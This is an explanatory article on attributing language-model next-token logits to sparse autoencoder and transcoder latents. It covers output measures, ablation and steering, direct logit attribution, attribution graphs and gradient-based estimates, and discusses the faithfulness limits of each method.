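# Attributing next-token probabilities to sparse latents, and testing the attributions by intervention

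## Sparse latents, logits and what it means to promote a token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. To explain why one token got a high probability, interpretability researchers look for the internal quantities that raised it. The model's raw activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom has one meaning, so researchers rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries, or latents, are zero on most tokens, and many have a meaning that a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code, or a plural subject. An attribution estimates how much one latent raised or lowered the score of a given next token on one input. To check it, researchers run the model again with the latent removed or turned up and measure how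 the token's score changes.

Much of this work builds on two papers from the AI company Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) decomposed activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents.

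### The residual stream and its sparse code

These models are transformers, which carry one vector per token position, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both read the residual stream and add their output back to it, so the vector at any depth is a running total. It makes sense to ask how much each term contributed to this total, provided the terms are meaningful.

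Single neurons are poor terms for an attribution because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but on this account the overlap is tolerable because only a few properties are present at a time. If this is right, one should look for the directions instead of studying single neurons.

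A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that researchers train on recorded activations of the model, leaving the model itself alone. Write h for the residual stream at some chosen layer. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i,

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed vector dᵢ, the latent's decoder direction, and adds up the results together with a constant vector b. Training penalises the squared distance between h and the decoder's output, and it also penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Whatever the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error ε. So

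h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

and the equation is exact, since ε is simply the remainder.

The remainder ε may not be small. In the Claude dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. For Pythia-70M, a much smaller open model, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of 1–15% of the variance, with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has coordinates. A list of attributions that covers only latents leaves out whatever ε contributed to the token.

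Most papers use the term "feature" for what this text calls a "latent". The size of an activation is meaningful only once the length of dᵢ is fixed. Marks and colleagues use decoder directions of length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply the activation by the length of the decoder vector and call the product the activation. The vector zᵢdᵢ that the latent contributes is the same either way.

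### Four ways to score a token

After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This yields one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit ℓ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Interpretability researchers have heavily studied prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Mary" with logit 3, "John" with logit 2 and "the" with logit 1, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to all three logits would multiply each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities would not change. A latent that did this would raise the logit of "Mary" by 1 without promoting any token.

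Whether a latent promotes a token thus depends on how the output is measured. The table gives the exact changes for four imaginary latents when the starting logits are 3, 2 and 1.

| What the latent adds | Logit of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to all three tokens | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 to "Mary" | +1 | +0.18 | +0.24 | +1 |
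| +1 to "Mary" and to "John" | +1 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0 |
| −1 to "John" | 0 | +0.12 | +0.17 | +1 |

The log-probability column follows from log pₜ = ℓₜ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Its gradient, meaning its rate of change as the activations change, is

∇ log pₜ = ∇ℓₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇ℓⱼ

which is the gradient of the target's logit minus the average of all the tokens' gradients, each weighted by that token's probability. For the latent that boosts both names, this gives 1 − (0.67 + 0.24), or about 0.09. The table has 0.06 because the probabilities themselves shift along the way and a gradient describes only the starting point, a gap that matters for any attribution computed from a single gradient.

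The weighted average includes the target token, so raising the target's logit adds less to its log-probability the more probable the target already is. Had "Mary" started with a logit of 8, its probability would have been 0.997, and one more point would have added only 0.002 to its log-probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this saturation. Raw probability also saturates near 1, and its response to a logit change varies at lower values too. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

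Many studies therefore use a logit difference, the logit of the target minus the logit of a chosen comparison token. Both tokens share the softmax's denominator, so this equals the difference between their log-probabilities, and the weighted average drops out of the gradient. Apart from layer normalisation, it is also linear in the final residual stream, so each term in the running total has its own share. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it because it cancels out the effect of any part of the model that boosts every name equally. Such a part helps to produce "Mary" but doesn't affect the choice of Mary over John.

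Their experiments also showed that measuring probability can miss components that suppress a token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has two attention heads (units of an attention block) that suppress the correct name in such sentences. Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt so that the originally correct name had an average probability of 0.03, then restored single heads to their original outputs to measure each head's effect. Since the average probability was already 0.03, no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold, whereas measuring the logit difference detected both heads. Measuring probability could also miss a latent that suppresses a token.

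A logit difference depends on the comparison token as well as the target. In the last row of the table, the difference rises by a full point although the latent does not change the logit of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that almost any damage to a model can produce such a rise if it flattens the output and the comparison token was the likely one, so they advise looking at the individual logits as well. The choice of comparison token also affects what the attribution explains. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and scored "Sacramento" against "Albany". The leading latents concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. With some other comparison tokens, latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography came up instead. The researchers suspected that these guided the model towards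 naming a city rather than continuing with some other phrase. Such latents would help explain why the model names a city at all, rather than why it chooses Sacramento.

### Changing one latent

To change a latent's activation from zᵢ to some other value z′ᵢ, researchers replace the residual stream by

h′ = h + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

and let the remaining layers run. Ablation sets z′ᵢ to a baseline value, usually zero. Steering sets it to something unusually large, or negative. If m is the chosen output measure, the effect of the latent's activation is m in the normal run minus m in the ablated run. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their formula a latent that promotes the token gets a negative number.

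The formula leaves the reconstruction error in place. If only the decoder's output were passed on, the model's output would change even when z′ᵢ equalled zᵢ, because ε would be missing. The measurement would then mix the effect of removing one latent with that of removing everything the dictionary missed, which for the Claude dictionaries could be as much as a third of the variance. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by splitting the residual stream into reconstruction and error, editing the reconstruction and adding the error back unchanged. This practice is common but not universal. The steering formula in Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) passes the decoder's output to the next layer without the error.

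The baseline value determines what an ablation tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an output of zero has no special meaning for an attention head or an MLP, and that the average over a dataset (mean ablation) is a slightly more principled replacement. Latents are different because they are usually zero, so setting one to zero tests what the model would have done had the latent not fired. But this can still produce a combination of latents that the model never encounters. If a latent for California is set to zero while those for Los Angeles and the Lakers stay active, the later layers may receive a vector unlike anything in training.

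Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input. "Spoofing" inserts false or contradictory information, which causes errors unrelated to the information lost. To estimate the harm from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage and compared it with mean and zero ablation, using GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 33% of the damage of mean ablation and 11% of the damage of zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by mean and zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing. These ratios are for whole components and may not hold for single latents, but they suggest that a large ablation effect is weaker evidence of importance than it appears.

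A baseline can also come from another prompt. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", score the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and use each latent's value on the other prompt as its baseline. This captures only what depends on the difference between the two prompts, here the grammatical number of the subject. Copying values from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the values they replace were necessary for the original behaviour, while copying original values into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

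Steering comes in two forms. Clamping fixes the latent at a chosen value on every token. Additive steering, which *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses, adds a fixed multiple of dᵢ to the activations regardless of the latent's value. On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping it to a value has the same effect as adding that multiple of dᵢ. Templeton and colleagues typically clamp a latent to between −10 and 10 times its maximum over the training data. Most of that range lies outside the values the latent takes on ordinary text.

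### Direct effect, total effect and sets of latents

The direct effect of the extra vector (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ is the change it makes to the logits through the residual stream and unembedding, not counting any changes in what later layers add. Later attention blocks and MLPs also take the changed residual stream as input, so their outputs can change too. The total effect includes both. A latent for the Lakers halfway through Claude presumably adds little to the logit of "Sacramento" directly, so its influence on that token has to come through later layers that link the team to its state and the state to its capital.

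Ordinary ablation and steering measure total effects. To isolate one route, researchers use path patching, in which the change reaches one chosen component while the others keep receiving their old input. Marks and colleagues call the quantity they estimate an "indirect effect", which can be confusing because it is the latent's total effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means an input's influence through an intermediate node, in this case the latent.

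Tests of single latents do not show whether a group of them accounts for a behaviour. For that, Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a set C as

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the average output measure of the full model, m(C) is the average when everything outside C sits at its mean value, and m(∅) is the average when everything, including C, sits at its mean value. Say the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model 1, and the model with only C intact 3.4. The faithfulness of C is then (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. A score above 1 is possible but isn't a good sign, because it can mean that C leaves out parts of the model that push against the answer.

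Completeness measures whether C leaves anything out. Marks and colleagues compute it as the faithfulness of everything outside C, which should be close to 0. A set can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, if the model computes the same answer in two separate places and C contains only one of them, C alone may be faithful, but removing it may change little because the other is enough to sustain the behaviour. Both scores also depend on how reconstruction errors are treated. Marks and colleagues allow them in C alongside the latents.

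### When it fires, what it could cause, what it did cause

Discussions of latents tend to conflate when a latent fires, what it could cause if someone increased its activation, and what it did cause on a particular input.

Researchers usually work out when a latent fires by reading the texts on which its activation is highest, and they name most latents this way. But these texts show only what the encoder detects. As Templeton and colleagues say of their own examples, a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function. Training doesn't rule this out, because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask for two interpretations of each latent, one of when it is active and one of its downstream effects, and treat agreement between them as something to verify.

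Arad and colleagues show that the tokens a latent fires on can be very different from the tokens it promotes. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one early-layer latent fires on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it makes the model repeat "school" over and over, with only an occasional "primary", as though the previous word had been "primary". A late-layer latent has a decoder direction that points towards "hair" and related tokens, and amplifying it by a suitable amount produces fluent sentences about hair. But the words on which it fires most strongly are not among those tokens, so a name based on its top examples would be a poor guide to what it does.

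A latent's potential effect can differ from its actual effect on a given prompt. Arad and colleagues measured potential on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", raising the latent by ten times the highest activation found there. If the hair latent is zero throughout some other prompt, zero ablation changes nothing, so the latent contributes nothing to the next token there, whatever it can do when forced. A latent may also be strongly active and have a large effect elsewhere, yet raise the logits of the target and its rival equally on this prompt. Only attribution and ablation assess what a latent did on a particular input, and their results always depend on the baseline value and the output measure.

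## Following the linear path from a latent to a token

The least compute-intensive way to estimate a latent's effect on the next token is to multiply the latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits. This requires no prompt and gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The latent directly promotes the highest-scoring tokens and directly suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a latent in layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B whose ten highest-scoring tokens are nearly all forms of "your", some of them in other languages.

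On a particular prompt, the size of the effect also depends on the latent's activation and on the final layer normalisation. Write uₜ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token t, and σ for the number by which the normalisation divides the residual stream on this prompt. The latent's direct contribution to the logit of t is

zᵢ (dᵢ · uₜ) / σ

and this estimate goes by the name of direct logit attribution. Suppose that σ is 4 and that a latent with activation 6 has a product dᵢ · uₜ of 2 for "Mary" and 0.5 for "John". It adds 3 points to the logit of "Mary" and 0.75 to that of "John", so it raises the logit difference by 2.25. As long as σ keeps its observed value, the contributions of all the terms in the residual stream add up to the logit.

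### One layer and many layers

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, this estimate is nearly exact. Their dictionary covers the neurons of the MLP, so a decoder direction passes through two fixed matrices, first the MLP's output weights and then the unembedding. No later layer processes the latent's output, so its direct effect equals its total effect, except that removing the latent slightly changes the length of the residual stream and therefore σ. The researchers could therefore compare their interpretation of a latent, based on its top examples, with the tokens it promotes.

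In a deep model, later layers also respond to the latent's vector, but direct attribution gives the latent no credit for what they write in response. The final normalisation also shrinks the latent's direct contribution if the residual stream grows after the latent has written to it. In many models the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also reports this growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. If the stream becomes ten times longer after a latent has written to it, σ grows tenfold too, and the latent's direct contribution shrinks to a tenth. One conjecture is that models discard old information this way, making it small relative to the rest of the stream instead of deleting it. Later layers must then keep rewriting whatever the model still needs, and direct attribution credits those layers rather than the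 latent that introduced the information.

A model can also erase information when a later component writes the negative of what an earlier one wrote. A published counterexample to direct logit attribution describes such erasure, called memory management, in a four-layer language model. Suppose an early latent's vector adds 3 points to the logit for "Mary" and a later attention head cancels it by adding −3. Direct attribution lists a strong promoter of "Mary" and a strong suppressor. But if researchers ablate the latent, the head has nothing left to cancel and the logit doesn't change. Both numbers are correct as terms in a sum, but neither predicts the effect of removing the latent.

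### How many latents point at tokens

Liu and Deng estimated what share of latents the logit lens can describe in sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a latent as "semantic" if its promoted tokens passed three tests. The ten highest-scoring tokens had to have similar spellings, their embeddings had to point in similar directions, and the scores of the top hundred had to concentrate on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of latents passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama.

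None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the measure's median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. When they varied the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the share in both Gemma models fell from about 50% to 10%, so the figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the choice of cutoffs. The tests are also specific to one kind of token effect. A latent that promotes the names of many sports has an intelligible effect on the output but could easily fail on spelling. An analysis of weights alone has no prompt and therefore no σ, so Liu and Deng normalise each decoder direction by itself. This preserves the order of the tokens but affects how concentrated their scores appear.

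The pattern across depth is less sensitive to the cutoffs. In Llama, the share of passing latents is close to zero in the early layers and exceeds half in the last one. In the Gemma models, it is high at both ends and low in the middle. Gemma uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token, whereas Llama uses separate matrices. An early Gemma latent that recognises "your" in the text can therefore look like one that predicts "your". When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder weights with its input embeddings instead, many early latents passed, which suggests that these latents mostly recognise tokens.

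To check whether the lists correspond to real effects, Liu and Deng sampled eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama. In every layer they took 100 passing latents, ran the text on which each fires most strongly, and set the latent to zero. The median change in the logit of the latent's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for latents that failed all three tests but fired at the same position. The gap was also wide when they measured the change in the whole output distribution, so it does not come only from the choice of token. However, they matched the comparison latents on the length of the decoder direction and not on activation, and they used texts chosen because the passing latent fires most strongly there, so some of the gap may reflect larger activations. They also report absolute changes, so it is unclear how often removing a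 latent lowered the logit, as the list would predict.

Latents that fail the tests can still influence the next token, for instance by changing attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions, and brings in information mostly from the best matches. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how each latent would alter the queries and keys in the following layer. By their criterion, 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B would concentrate nearly all of some head's attention on a few other latents, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama. In at least 93% of pairs, removing such a latent changed the head's attention more than removing a comparison latent did.

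These shares cover all latents, including those that passed the token tests, so one latent can both promote particular tokens and be involved in attention. In the Gemma models, though, the latents that failed the token tests were on average more involved in attention in most layers, and a list of promoted tokens cannot describe that kind of effect.

### Replacing the MLPs with sparse latents

To attribute effects in later layers to a latent, researchers must follow its vector through attention blocks and MLPs, neither of which is linear. The MLPs are particularly difficult because the vector reaches many neurons at once, and each neuron's response depends on everything else it receives. *Transcoders* can avoid this difficulty. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, while a transcoder learns to approximate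 an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer of sparse latents. The connection from an earlier latent to a later one through the residual stream is then the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction, which is the same on every prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea across layers. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the latents' activations a(l) and the approximate MLP output ŷ(l) are

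a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

where the E and D matrices hold the encoder and decoder weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero while leaving larger ones unchanged. Training penalises the squared distance between ŷ(l) and the real MLP's output, together with a measure of how many latents are active. The researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models. With the largest dictionaries, an average token activated 88 latents in the first model and 235 in the second, and the reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%.

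Swapping every MLP for its approximation yields a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This rate may understate the replacement's accuracy, because the researchers excluded trivial cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers also feed into later ones and accumulate. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher rate for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose replacement matched the original on 98.7% of tokens in prompts from the study's own task. The two rates are weak evidence about which replacement is better, because they come from different models, transcoders and prompts, and an agreement rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

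For attribution, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold these fixed in the replacement. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce in each layer. All activations and logits then match the original exactly. This match is no evidence that the latents are good, because the corrections would make up for even a useless dictionary. The important measure is how much of the computation runs through latents rather than corrections.

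### Building an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each latent's threshold. An attribution graph represents this simplified computation for one prompt and one next token. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each token position, the reconstruction errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes can influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to an error node ends there, and the graph doesn't explain what produced the error.

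Each edge measures the direct effect of a source s on a target t:

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input changes as aₛ increases. This rate sums every route from s to t that goes only through residual connections and frozen attention heads. Routes through another latent are counted in that latent's edges. The researchers find all the edges into a target with one backward pass from it, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors as constants. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Edges into a logit extend direct logit attribution by including routes through attention heads that carry information from earlier positions.

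A latent's edge to the logit still leaves out what it does through other latents. Consider a logit that receives 1 point from latent A and 3 points from latent B. Latent B's own input is 4, of which 3 comes from A, 0.6 from a token embedding and 0.4 from an error node. Suppose that A receives all of its input from token embeddings. A accounts directly for 25% of the logit's input and, through B, for another 75% of 75%, so its total influence is about 81%. An analysis of direct effects would credit it with the 25% alone. Ameisen and colleagues do this calculation for all nodes at once. They scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, put the results in a matrix M, and compute

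M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of M adds the paths that are one step longer. Before scaling, they take the absolute value of every edge. The resulting influence therefore ranks latents by importance without saying whether they promote or suppress the token. For the direction of the effect, one has to look at the signed edges or change the latent and see what happens.

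The same calculation yields two scores for the whole graph. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the example it is 92.5%, because the error node supplies a tenth of B's input and B supplies three-quarters of the logit's. *Completeness* measures how much of the input to important nodes comes directly from nodes other than error nodes, so a path gets partial credit even if an error node appears further back.

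Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then do the same for the edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87.

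The remaining latents often overlap in meaning, so the researchers sort them into groups by hand. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball", the grouped graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general. The other runs from latents for Jordan and other celebrities to basketball latents, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Attribution for the logit difference between these two tokens would go mainly to the second path. The researchers did not measure how much of the output these hand-made diagrams explain, because they deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

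### What the frozen parts hide

Freezing attention makes the graph linear, but the graph then can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to latents that fire after the option letter "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. If Liu and Deng are right about how many latents direct attention, this is a considerable gap, because the graph leaves out that effect of those latents.

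The graph also leaves out latents that are inactive on the prompt, although their inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the declining latents are at zero. The researchers discovered this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, since a graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown it.

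### Checking the graphs by perturbing the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Typically they set each latent in a group to the negative of its normal activation and observed how the other groups and the next token changed. In the basketball example, suppressing either the sport latents or the Jordan latents had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

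The addition test was more demanding. For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path that computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for the 9 should likewise have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the division into separate paths, but not an exact account of how each path computes its digit.

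Several choices made a positive result more likely. Setting latents to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers used negative values, sometimes with several times the magnitude of the original activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For each group, they also chose the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect on the logit. They kept the attention patterns fixed in the original model as well, so the experiments could not detect effects that run through changes in attention. Under these conditions, as they acknowledge, a direct edge between two latents is almost certain to pass, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The experiments therefore test the graph only through indirect effects further along a path.

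Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test without selected examples. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph and measured the change in the model's output distribution. A latent's total influence predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. Counting indirect paths therefore made the attribution more accurate about the original model, at least with attention frozen. For pairs of latents, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is high enough to help choose which latents to test, but the ablations are still needed to measure their effects.

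### Scores for graphs in 2026

Later work has produced more such graphs and mostly evaluates them by replacement score and completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and gives results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of distributing a fixed number of active latents across layers, using 100 prompts. The table shows their results alongside those for two graphs of a single prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, one using a cross-layer transcoder and the other a separate transcoder for each layer.

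| Source | Type of transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 0.578 | 0.889 |

Comparing scores between papers is risky because they depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active latents. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, letting the layers share a budget of 360 latents per token, instead of giving each layer a fixed number, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. Replacement scores are consistently lower than completeness scores, so most inputs to the important nodes have a named source, but much of the influence still traces back to error nodes.

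A high score means latents carry most of the influence inside the graph. Neither score requires intervening on the original model, so a graph could score close to 1 and still describe a mechanism that model does not use.

### When the replacement works differently

The local replacement model and the original match exactly on the prompt itself. To test whether they also work the same way, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared how their activations shifted. One layer after the change, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries reproduce activations better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the shift and worse still on its size, so better reconstruction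 does not guarantee a more faithful account of the computation.

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong by taking shortcuts. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaces all seven with latents in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. The resulting graph is simpler, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 on a similar prompt about capitals. But it omits an interaction found in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce one another. If this interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model arrives at "Denmark".

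The training objective can reward such shortcuts. If a model computes something in layer 1 and uses the result in layer 2, a faithful account needs two active latents. But when the output of layer 2 is predictable from the input to layer 1, one latent that writes to both layers can reproduce the same outputs with a lower sparsity penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations, so its explanation matched the model's behaviour but misdescribed how the model produced it. A LessWrong post on the same work adds preliminary evidence from real language models, in which per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

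This mistake shifts credit from one latent to another. When there is a shortcut, the graph attributes the whole effect to the early latent and none of it to the intermediate step. Someone who wanted to block the output by intervening on the intermediate step would find no latent for it in the graph.

Per-layer transcoders avoid shortcuts across layers, but they can still misrepresent the MLP they replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how small changes in the input alter the output. The attribution graph's edges are computed with the transcoder's Jacobian, so a mismatch affects the attributions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copy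 a single MLP neuron. The other latents together reached about 0.05.

This result is uncomfortable because latents were meant to replace neurons as the unit of analysis. In late layers, the neuron-like latents account for more than half of all activations, and in nearly every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, they made up at least 40% of the graph nodes in the last third of the model. The remaining latents often have clear meanings, such as a particular pair of words, but most did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders in a replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this for raw neurons, but after they added one trained linear map to the neurons' output, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did.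 Even with the map, the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders, so some of what transcoders reconstruct appears to have little effect on the next token.

The Jacobian describes only small changes, so a latent that matches it poorly might still predict the result of a full ablation. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran such an ablation test for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier research had traced the computation to 28 neurons in one layer. Most of the transcoder latents that write to the relevant part of the residual stream were copies of those neurons, and only the copies had strong causal effects. Ablating their contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

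## Estimating a latent's effect with one gradient

Ablating a latent measures its effect in the original model, but each ablation requires a separate run. Researchers can instead estimate the results of all these ablations from a single gradient, without using a replacement model or freezing attention.

To derive the estimate, take one prompt and vary only the activation zᵢ of one latent at one token position, letting the later layers respond. The output measure m, such as a logit difference, then depends on a single number, and its graph is a curve. Ablation compares the height of the curve at the observed activation zᵢ with its height at the baseline value z′ᵢ. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve with its tangent at zᵢ:

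m(z′ᵢ) ≈ m(zᵢ) + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ) ∂m/∂zᵢ

The latent's effect, m(zᵢ) − m(z′ᵢ), is therefore roughly (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) ∂m/∂zᵢ. Raising zᵢ by a small amount moves the residual stream by that amount times dᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope is then the dot product of dᵢ with the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream. Write gₖ for this gradient at token position k, and zᵢₖ for the latent's activation there. Then

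attribution of latent i at position k = (zᵢₖ − z′ᵢ)(gₖ · dᵢ)

With a baseline of zero, this is simply activation times gradient.

Direct logit attribution is a special case. For a latent that writes to the final residual stream, the gradient of token t's logit is uₜ/σ if one treats σ as a constant. For latents in earlier layers, gₖ also includes effects that pass through later attention blocks and MLPs, including changes in which tokens the heads attend to, so the score estimates the total effect.

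The estimate is exact only if m is linear between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) relates the leading error term to the curvature of m between them, which can be large where the output saturates.

### One backward pass for every latent

A single backward pass from m yields gₖ for every token position. Scoring a latent then takes one dot product and one multiplication. Ablation requires more computation, because the later layers have to process each altered residual stream separately. For exact results, Templeton and colleagues needed one forward pass for every active latent at every position. With 300 active latents on each of 20 tokens, that would be 6,000 forward passes. The gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes.

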